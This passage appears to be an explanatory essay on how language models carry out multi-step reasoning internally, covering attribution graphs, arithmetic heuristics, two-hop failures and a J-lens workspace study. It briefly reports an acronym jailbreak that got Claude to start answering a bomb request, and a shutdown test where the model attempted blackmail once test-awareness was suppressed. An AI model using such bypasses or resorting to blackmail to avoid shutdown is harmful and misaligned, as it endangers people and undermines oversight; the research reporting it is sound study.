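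because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs something in between, and the features for pairs of digits fill this role.

These features also work outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. In another case, the model had to complete "(4 + 5) * 3 ==". The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards the output "9", but features that respond to the type of expression activated circuits that used the 9 in the multiplication,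 and the model answered 27. The model can use the same result as an answer or as an intermediate step, depending on what the problem requires.

### A bag of heuristics

The claim that models add by combining rules of thumb predates these graphs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four open models solve short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Its main results are for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

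To find the parts that mattered, the researchers ran the model on one problem, such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced the output of a single attention head or feed-forward block with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how far the probabilities shifted from the first problem's answer to the second's. A few heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers produced the answer. When the researchers set everything outside this circuit to its average value, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave to the correct answer.

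Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Many of them follow rules a person can recognise. In the example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its rule, and 158 gets the highest score because it fits many of the rules. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

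The researchers tested this account with two kinds of ablation. In the first, they removed all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. In the second, they removed the neurons that best matched the rules relevant to a particular problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules. In Pythia, removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. When the model made mistakes, it still had neurons whose rules applied, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

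Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. This is strong evidence that these models don't use anything like column addition, but weaker evidence that the heuristics have no order, because the study classified neurons individually and did not trace the connections between them. Some of the neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to pass information to later layers instead of favouring an answer. Ameisen and colleagues did trace the connections between features, found that simple heuristics feed into more precise ones, and proposed the phrase "graph of heuristics". Nikankin and colleagues also caution that people chose the categories of heuristics, and that a model which reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

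### Why two known facts may not combine

In the Dallas example, the model found Texas in time to use it. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model knows both facts but gets the two-hop question wrong. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could still answer with a piece missing. For example, if a model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is", an association between the song and the answer was enough.

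They then copied activations from the position of "Imagine" into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the activations represent. The description included the intermediate entity in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The table gives the average layer at which the method first found each entity, excluding cases where it didn't find that entity.

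| Model | Number of layers | Intermediate, when the model was right | Intermediate, when it was wrong | Final answer, when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

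In all six models, the intermediate came before the answer, which fits a two-step process. The evidence that models fail because they find the intermediate too late is more mixed. In four models it appeared later when the answer was wrong, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier. Using activations from later layers corrected up to 66% of wrong answers, which is better evidence. However, the researchers counted a question as corrected if any combination of layers worked, so this figure indicates how many failures could be corrected by someone who already knew which layers to use.

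Timing also doesn't explain the two-hop curse, in which a model that has learned two facts separately can't combine them without writing out the intermediate. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* offers a hypothesis. Suppose a model learns separately that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. From the first fact it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, and from the second it learns to use "Hay" as an input. When someone asks where Russ's spouse was born, a single internal state has to do both jobs, and a state suited to producing "Hay" may not work for looking up facts about Hay. Writing the name solves the problem because the name then comes back into the model as an ordinary input token. Yu and colleagues, whose work is described in a survey by Pan and colleagues, found something that fits this hypothesis. In some wrong answers, higher-layer features for the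 intermediate were strong enough to outweigh the correct final answer.

Newer studies mostly support this explanation and suggest ways to prevent the failure. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added a trivial task to artificial training data, in which the model had to map each intermediate to itself. Models trained with this task reliably answered two-hop questions they hadn't trained on, whereas without it a model could learn the two facts in terms of unrelated features. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models succeeded when the second hop resembled their training and always failed when it didn't. In the failures, the lower layers still formed the right intermediate, but the upper layers had mainly learned to turn it into an output. A training method that made the model reuse the same circuits substantially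 improved the results. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failure to fine-tuning, the further training that adds new facts to a finished model. Fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to output, but the second hop needs an entity to look up. When the researchers stored new facts in the form the second hop uses, models combined them more often than they combined facts they already knew.

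The curse therefore looks like a result of how training stores facts, not a general inability of transformers to chain them. In the failed cases, a state carries information about Hay, but the second step can't use it, so finding an intermediate answer inside a model isn't enough to show that the answer is part of a line of reasoning.

Models can fail at two-step reasoning even when the facts are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when a prompt contains distracting premises. To study why, they trained a three-layer transformer on an artificial version of the task. It guessed like the larger models for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy when it learned to ignore the distractions. Pan and colleagues describe a similar change in transformers that Wang and colleagues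 trained from scratch on logical facts. A circuit that combined facts gradually replaced one that memorised answers, and this happened sooner when the training data contained more examples of facts that follow from others. The same architecture can learn either a shortcut or a sequence of steps, depending partly on the data.

### Parallel routes to one answer

Some models rely on heuristics alone. According to Pan and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found that models solving arithmetic problems without writing out the steps often ignored the order of operations. This worked on problems with a fixed template, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the premises. Ju and colleagues found neurons that directly link the first entity in a two-hop question to the last, so a model could keep giving the old answer after someone edited the fact in between.

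Other circuits combine step-by-step computation with heuristics. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through a tree. It worked backwards from the goal, one level of the tree per layer, and followed several parts of the path in parallel. When the path was too long for its layers, it used a rule that looked one step ahead.

Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms at work in Claude 3.5 Haiku on almost every prompt. In one prompt, the model had to say which other symptom to ask about when a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain on the upper right side of her abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure. Features for pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. These activated features for further signs of preeclampsia, and the model suggested asking about visual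 disturbances. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active, and when the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits those disorders. The model had thus gone from symptoms to a diagnosis to a further symptom, with an alternative diagnosis available. In another medical case, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had compared how likely that symptom was under two possible diagnoses.

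A failed safeguard provides the clearest case of separate computations that merely yield a sensible word. A user asked Claude to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make one. Claude wrote "BOMB" and began to answer before it refused. According to the graph, a separate pathway contributed each letter, and the pathways came together only in the output probabilities. No internal state stood for the whole word before Claude had written it, so nothing could activate the features that normally lead to a refusal. (Even after writing the word, Claude took a sentence to refuse, apparently because it hadn't connected the word with the request for instructions.)

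When a model adds 36 and 59, by contrast, the estimate and the last digit activate features for the sum itself. We therefore can't tell much about whether a computation is reasoning from its use of parallel pathways. It matters more whether partial results become states that later steps can use, or only add up in the output. In the Dallas question, the preeclampsia case and the addition, partial results do become such states, and intervening on those states changes the answer in ways that fit their content. These cases are better described as short sequences of steps with parallel pathways than as collections of unrelated rules. The neurons in the bag of heuristics are somewhere in between, since most of the evidence concerns how their contributions add up.

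### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. We can't conclude from this that models reason in steps a quarter of the time, because the other three quarters may include orderly reasoning that the method misses, as well as computations that have no short description.

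The largest known gap is attention. The method holds attention weights constant, so a graph can show that information moved between positions but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", but it omits that an attention head selected the word that had followed "Aunt" before. When Claude had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to the position of option B, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. Anthropic researchers have since developed a way to trace attention scores back to pairs of features, which should close part of this gap.

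Error terms are another problem because they affect later features but are themselves unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malicious software written in scrambled capital letters, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature can matter because something has suppressed it. The researchers found the circuit that makes Claude decline questions about unknown people only when they compared prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names.

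Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a label such as "say during" covers many narrower features. A box marked "Texas" in a simplified graph is also a group of features that somebody put together. Lindsey and colleagues reduced the risk of grouping features to get the results they wanted by fixing the groups before they measured the effects of interventions.

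Even a correct graph can make a computation look simpler than it is, because a feature that writes to all later layers replaces a whole chain of similar features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues also tried a substitute model with separate features for each layer. It produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the usual method reduces to features in the first layer. It also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the city and country features kept strengthening one another. If the original model does the same, "first Copenhagen, then Denmark" describes the beginning correctly but leaves out this repeated strengthening.

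## Do the intermediate results meet in one shared workspace?

In the attribution graph for the Dallas question, features for Texas fed into one particular step, which looked up the capital. The graph doesn't show whether the steps that look up the governor or the largest city of Texas would have used the same features. If they would, the model has something like a shared store of results, but if each kind of question uses its own features for Texas, the model is closer to a collection of separate routes.

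In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a shared workspace. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that people can report whatever is in the brain's workspace. So they first searched for internal contents that a model could put into words, then tested whether the model also reasons with them. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

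### The Jacobian lens

To find reportable contents, the researchers developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it gives a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

Imagine changing one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount, then letting the remaining layers run. The change affects the residual stream at the last layer, both at the same position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. Mathematicians call a table of all such effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers, a Jacobian matrix. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables:

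$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers the positions in a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, which resemble the text that models train on. Multiplying an activation $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ gives an estimate of what it would contribute to the last layer in a typical context. The model's own unembedding matrix $W_U$ then converts this into a score for each token:

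$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The tokens with the highest scores form a readout, a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model say.

Averaging matters because with a single text we could confuse what an activation represents with what the model is using it for. For example, when the model has to say how many legs a spider has, strengthening a direction for "spider" would make it more likely to write "8", so a Jacobian from this question alone might lead us to label the direction "8". In most other texts about spiders, the direction is unrelated to that number but still makes the word "spider" more likely. Averaging keeps the effect that recurs across contexts, so the direction is labeled "spider".

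The logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used in their filler experiments, is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing. Its readouts are similar to the J-lens's in late layers but mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output from each layer, which makes it worse at finding intermediate results. On a question whose intermediate result was Mars and whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from just over a third of the way through the network.

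### The J-space

The J-lens gives one vector per token at each layer. A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so by combining enough of these vectors one could produce any activation whatsoever. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as the set of all points that one can reach by adding up $k$ J-lens vectors $v_i$, each with a strength $a_i$ that isn't negative:

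$$\mathcal{F} = \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i \;:\; |S| = k,\; a_i \ge 0 \Big\}$$

They usually set $k$ to 25 or less. The point in this set closest to an activation is the activation's J-space component, and the rest is the remainder. The J-space component accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

Readouts make sense only from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones show little except the next token. The researchers call this middle band the workspace. They don't know whether the early layers lack reportable contents or the lens fails to find them.

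The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was in the readout just before the model wrote it, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model wrote "Rugby". This is unsurprising because the lens is built from effects on output tokens. For a more demanding test, they started with concept representations obtained without the lens. They split each one into its J-space component and the remainder, and gave both parts equal strength. Swapping the J-space components of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swapping the remainders, even though the remainders made up about 93% of the original representations.

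The J-space can also hold content unrelated to the text the model is writing. While Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly, it had to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out. Partway through "crookedly", the readouts went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" as the layers progressed, but none of this appeared in the copied sentence. In another test, the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" rose in the readouts, while a separate measure of the code's language, taken outside the J-space, hardly changed. The model could thus represent the imagined language while still representing the actual one.

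### Swapping an intermediate

To test whether the model reasons with these contents, the researchers gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the readouts from the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from "8" to "6". They also asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English word "big" appeared in the readouts, and swapping it for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

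They then tried 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the intermediate result with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of intermediates took effect earlier in the network than swaps of answers, by a median of about 17%. This is evidence against the possibility that swapping intermediates simply inserts the answer, which could happen if the spider direction contained a little of "8" and the ant direction a little of "6". In that case, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

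Another experiment measured how much of an intermediate's effect depends on the J-space. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers averaged the activations from other prompts that implied the same intermediate, such as China, but asked different things about it. They subtracted the average for all intermediates and split the result into a J-space component and a remainder, as before. Swapping the J-space components changed the answer to match the new intermediate in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves. Swapping the remainders changed it in 28%. This smaller effect also came mostly through the J-space, since it fell to 6% when the researchers held the intermediate's J-space values at their levels from an undisturbed run.

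These results show that the reportable part of an intermediate accounts for most of its effect, despite being a small part of it. They don't explain why the J-space swap failed in 39% of trials. The model may have used a shortcut in those trials, or the J-lens may have given the wrong direction for the intermediate.

The clearest evidence that one result follows from another comes from a calculation. The researchers asked Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. In the J-lens readouts, 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later (which would be about three layers in a 36-layer model), and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers checked this order with interventions that didn't use the J-lens. Replacing the representation of 21 with that of another number changed the answer only around the depth where the lens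 had shown 21, and replacing 42 changed it only in later layers.

In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts for the same problem also included "doubled", as if the model had combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation. The researchers swapped several of these contents one at a time, and each time the number in the last column became the model's most likely answer.

| Swap | Calculation that follows from it | Answer |
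|---|---|---|
| None | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 49 |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "Doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The inserted 63 led to 70 in one place and 133 in the other, so the later steps operated on whatever number they received, and the insertion didn't just push the model towards a particular answer. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so it seems that the first addition ran outside the J-space and only its result entered.

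### One result, many uses

If a model has a shared store, a single change to it should affect every step that reads from it. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts asking for France's capital, language and continent, and swapped France for China in the same way in each. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

They repeated this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

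The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that the J-lens directions for number words may differ from the ones the model uses. Swapping the 4 or the 17 in the calculation with 21 and 42 didn't work either, so another possible explanation is that numbers in the prompt enter the J-space less readily than numbers the model works out. Many different steps can use the representation of a country, but the same may not be true of everything the model represents.

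The model's weights also favour J-space contents. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplify the outputs of single neurons no more than random ones. Some attention heads copy J-lens vectors from one position to another particularly well. To test what these heads do, the researchers added a concept to the activations while the model read a prompt, told it that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked what it noticed. Switching off the 1% of heads that copied J-lens vectors best reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads didn't reduce it at all. On ordinary text, switching off the best copying heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

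J-space contents can affect decisions as well as answers to factual questions. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. As the model read the emails, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readouts. Without intervention, it wrote in 71% of its responses that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it called the situation a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It usually still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one influence on its behaviour.

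A training experiment supports the link between what a model could report and what it does. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on honesty and other principles if someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They tested it without interruptions, on cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug and the model had to summarise the agent's progress. The training lowered its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but made no difference to the original model's. On a second benchmark, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

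### What the model does without the J-space

Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French in the J-space. When they asked what language a passage was in, the model said French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task, whether or not the swap changed the model's response.

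Line lengths provide an even clearer case. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model must track how many characters it has used. Claude does this well, but no numbers appeared in the readouts while it did. When the researchers changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties, the line breaks stayed where they were. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed it from F to S. The swap covered every position in the text, not just the question as the language swap had, so the model can't have recovered the original count from the J-space at another position. It seems to hold the count in one form for breaking lines and convert it to another when it has to report it or reason with it.

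The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position from a range of layers. They left in the vectors for tokens the model was about to consider as the next word. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but most predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

Across fourteen tasks, Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a passage, picking the odd one out, and judging the sentiment or grammar of a sentence. It did much worse on analogies, simple ciphers, summaries, translation, sonnets and trivia questions, where it scored well below an undisturbed Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths word problems fell far more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out its reasoning. This makes sense if written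 steps can do some of what the J-space normally does.

The tasks the model could still do well mostly involve choosing or copying an answer, while those it did worse on mostly involve producing one. Part of the difference may therefore come from the form of the answer rather than from a division between automatic processing and reasoning. For example, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study, *global workspace*, includes recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The model could still pick the right fact from a list, but it had trouble answering trivia questions without one.

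The experiments with language and line length don't have this problem, because the researchers could compare different uses of the same information. They are good evidence that a model can produce sensible text through computations separate from the contents it can report. A fluent paragraph in Spanish is therefore weak evidence that the model reasoned while writing it.

### How much fits at once?

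At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active beyond what chance would produce. That is far more than the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, but several vectors can express one idea.

To count ideas instead, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the readouts at any one position contained only about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers, and just one or two in a single layer. When the words belonged to the same category, the readouts contained nearly the whole list after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The model apparently represented "animals" through many animal names at once, rather than storing each one separately. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the readouts within a few words.

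Whether the J-space can hold two things at once depends on what they are. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on both citrus fruits and farm animals. Words for the two often appeared at the same position, about as often as expected by chance. When the model had to think of citrus fruits and solve an arithmetic problem, the fruit and the result rarely appeared at the same position. In 72% of trials the result still ranked high in the readouts somewhere in the sentence, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task. People also show interference when they do two things at once, but it isn't clear that the cause is the same.

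A limited store would be more like the brain's workspace if contents entered it suddenly, as in ignition. Dehaene and Naccache commented on a draft of the study and pointed out that it hadn't shown this (their final version is in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026)). They suggested presenting a stimulus at different strengths, such as an image at varying contrast, to see whether the J-space switches on at a threshold. Anthropic's researchers later added a related experiment with ambiguous inputs. In sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's starting vector with a mixture of two countries:

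$$(1 - \alpha)\, e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

As they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, the activations in the early layers moved gradually from country B to country A. From about 38% of the way through the network, the activations stayed close to country B and then switched abruptly to country A. With the most ambiguous mixtures, the model represented one country in some sentences and the other in the rest, rather than something halfway between.

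This resembles ignition, and the switch begins at about the depth where the readouts start to make sense. The researchers measured the switch without using the J-lens, so their method didn't produce this match. But the part of the activations outside the J-space also switched, only slightly later and less sharply. The experiment therefore shows that the model settles on one interpretation of its input at a certain stage, but not that this happens because the interpretation has entered a shared workspace.

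### Single words without grammar

The J-lens only works for concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" isn't a single token in Claude's vocabulary, so when the model read the emails about the affair, the readouts contained "black" and anyone looking at them had to guess the rest. The researchers built an extension, the template lens, which averages the model's activations at points where a particular word would come next. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven as the model answered a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

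A more serious limitation is that readouts are lists of words without grammar. If "dog", "man" and "bite" are all active, we can't tell who bit whom. Chalmers raised the same problem about lists of active concepts. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well combine its concepts into relations or assign them roles, but their method doesn't detect this. The swaps work best on questions that don't need such structure. For example, knowing that the animal is a spider is enough to recall how many legs it has.

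The lens also leaves out most of the causes of an answer. When the researchers used J-lens vectors to draw an attribution graph of the calculation, most of the influence on the output came from the rest of the activations, which they grouped together without labels. The steps from 21 to 42 to 49 are real, but each relies on a lot of computation that the readouts don't show.

### A set, a stream or a workspace?

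Anthropic asked several outside experts to comment on the study, among them Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to the method, also reproduces a small example on an open model. Such checks are useful because people outside Anthropic can't examine Claude's activations. Anthropic has published its code and the prompts from the main experiments, so others can repeat the experiments on open models.

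The most detailed discussion of whether the results show a single shared store is by Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, and Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities. They distinguish three claims, each stronger than the last.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Privileged set | The model can report some of its representations, control them and reason flexibly with them |
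| Privileged stream | These representations also form a cohesive whole, for example because the same mechanisms govern what enters and how it affects other processes |
| Full global workspace | The stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them |

They think the study provides strong evidence for a privileged set. They don't object to Anthropic's use of the term "global workspace", but they aren't convinced that there is a stream.

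Their main reason is that the J-lens selects directions that make the model more likely to produce certain tokens, and these directions may have little else in common. They imagine a model with one set of mechanisms for contents useful in arithmetic and another for contents useful in creative writing, with little influence between them. The J-lens would find both sets of contents, and we might mistake them for one store. This selection could even explain why J-lens vectors have unusually wide effects, because directions with large effects on the output tend to have large effects inside the model too.

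Butlin and colleagues see some signs of a stream, but none is conclusive. A limited capacity would suggest that the contents compete for something they share, but the J-lens misses concepts that don't have their own token, so it may undercount what the model holds. The calculation shows that earlier contents shape later ones, as they must in reasoning, but not that everything in the J-space at a given moment influences what enters next, as Butlin and colleagues would expect of a cohesive stream. The attention heads that copy J-lens vectors copy them well *on average*, but each head may still copy only some of the contents, or copy them imperfectly.

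Gurnee and colleagues showed that what enters the J-space depends on the task. For example, the number of characters in a line appears there only when a question requires it. They haven't found the mechanism responsible. If a single mechanism let in all kinds of content, and what it let in depended on what was already there, that would be strong evidence for a stream. The closest evidence so far is that fruit and arithmetic tend not to appear together in the readouts, but this effect is modest and comes from a single combination of tasks.

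The evidence for a full workspace is weaker still. The study didn't find the specialised modules that global workspace theory describes, and Anthropic's researchers don't claim it did. A language model may consist of many overlapping circuits of different sizes, in which case it isn't clear what sending information to "all" of them would mean. The lack of modules matters less for our question, because they may be a peculiarity of brains and the idea of a thought process doesn't require them.

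Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, calling the study "a landmark in consciousness research". They are particularly struck that the J-space arose because it was useful, without anyone designing it. They think it makes information globally available in the way their theory requires, and that it shows early signs of self-monitoring. They also suggest that its contents at any moment may amount to a single "state of mind" rather than dozens of separate items. As co-founders of the theory that inspired the study, they have reason to welcome the result, but they also use a different standard. They ask whether many processes can use a piece of information, and the experiment with France and China shows that they sometimes can. Butlin and colleagues also ask whether all such pieces of information belong together.

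A model can reason about a particular problem without meeting this further requirement. In the calculation, 21 and "doubled" jointly produced 42, and that is integration whether or not the same mechanisms would help the model write a poem. But if arithmetic and poetry turned out to use separate mechanisms with little influence on each other, we should say the model has several lines of thought rather than one.

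## Does the reasoning carry over from one token to the next?

The common claim that a language model starts afresh at each token is false for ordinary transformers. The key-value cache keeps intermediate results from earlier positions, and later forward passes use them. If the model kept only the text and discarded everything else it computed, a single pass might still contain some reasoning, but only the words would connect it with the next pass.

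### What can a later position read?

Suppose gpt-oss-120b has answered "Austin" to the question about Dallas and is now processing that word to predict what follows. At each earlier position, layer 21 calculated keys and values from the residual stream after layer 20. Its attention heads now compare their queries with those keys. If the model had worked out Texas at the position of "Dallas" by the end of layer 20, layer 21 can read that result while processing "Austin", although the word "Texas" appears nowhere in the text.

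If $x_j^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $j$ after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer does, then

$$x_j^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, x_j^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Information can therefore move to later positions, but each move also takes it up a layer. Layers 1 to 20 at "Austin" can't use the result, because they read only from stages at which it didn't yet exist. Layer 21 might pick it up at one position and layer 26 something derived from it a few words later, but layer 36 is the last. Information can return to the lower layers only through the chosen token, whose vector enters layer 1 at the next position.

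*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows, in an experiment with implanted thoughts, that content can pass from one token position to another without appearing in the text. The researchers inserted "lightning" while Sonnet 4.5 read their question, and the model later reported a thought about lightning. The word wasn't in the question, and the insertion didn't make the model write it earlier in its reply, so the model must have got it from the stored keys and values. Something similar seems to happen without an insertion. When the researchers only made the model claim that it had noticed something, its most likely answer was "elephant", a word that had already appeared in the readouts while it was reading the question.

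Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing how long such content stays usable, based on experiments in which people and animals have to link two events separated by a delay. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last (whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last), and the number of words in between varies. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results indicate that removing J-space contents impairs the prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent. The keys and values for "violin" stay in the cache, so the removal may have disrupted the lookup instead of the storage. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model keeps "violin" active throughout the gap, as a person would have to.

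The cache can hold far more information than the text. One token of gpt-oss-120b conveys at most 17.6 bits. The cache stores 36,864 numbers for each position, which take up about 590,000 bits at 16 bits per number, more than 33,000 times as much. After 1,000 tokens, the model can use about 21 million cached numbers to compute the next position, because half of its layers use only the last 128 tokens. These figures don't measure how much of that capacity holds useful content.

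In another sense, though, the cache contains nothing that isn't already in the text. A forward pass involves no randomness, so the tokens and the weights determine every number in the cache. If the software deleted the cache halfway through an answer and processed the whole text again, it would get the same keys and values back, apart from tiny rounding differences, and the model could carry on. Only "lightning" would be lost, because it came from an intervention. The cache still saves the model from repeating earlier computation, just as a mathematician who has her third lemma in her notes doesn't have to derive it again from the axioms.

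### Planning a rhyme

A model might also compute something specifically for later use. Rhyming verse is a good place to look for this, because the word at the end of a line limits what can come before it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", it had candidate rhymes ready at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. At the line break, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the features for both words and inserted those for "green" there, the last word could change. The same intervention at any other position had no effect, so the choice of the last word depended on results that the model had stored several tokens earlier.

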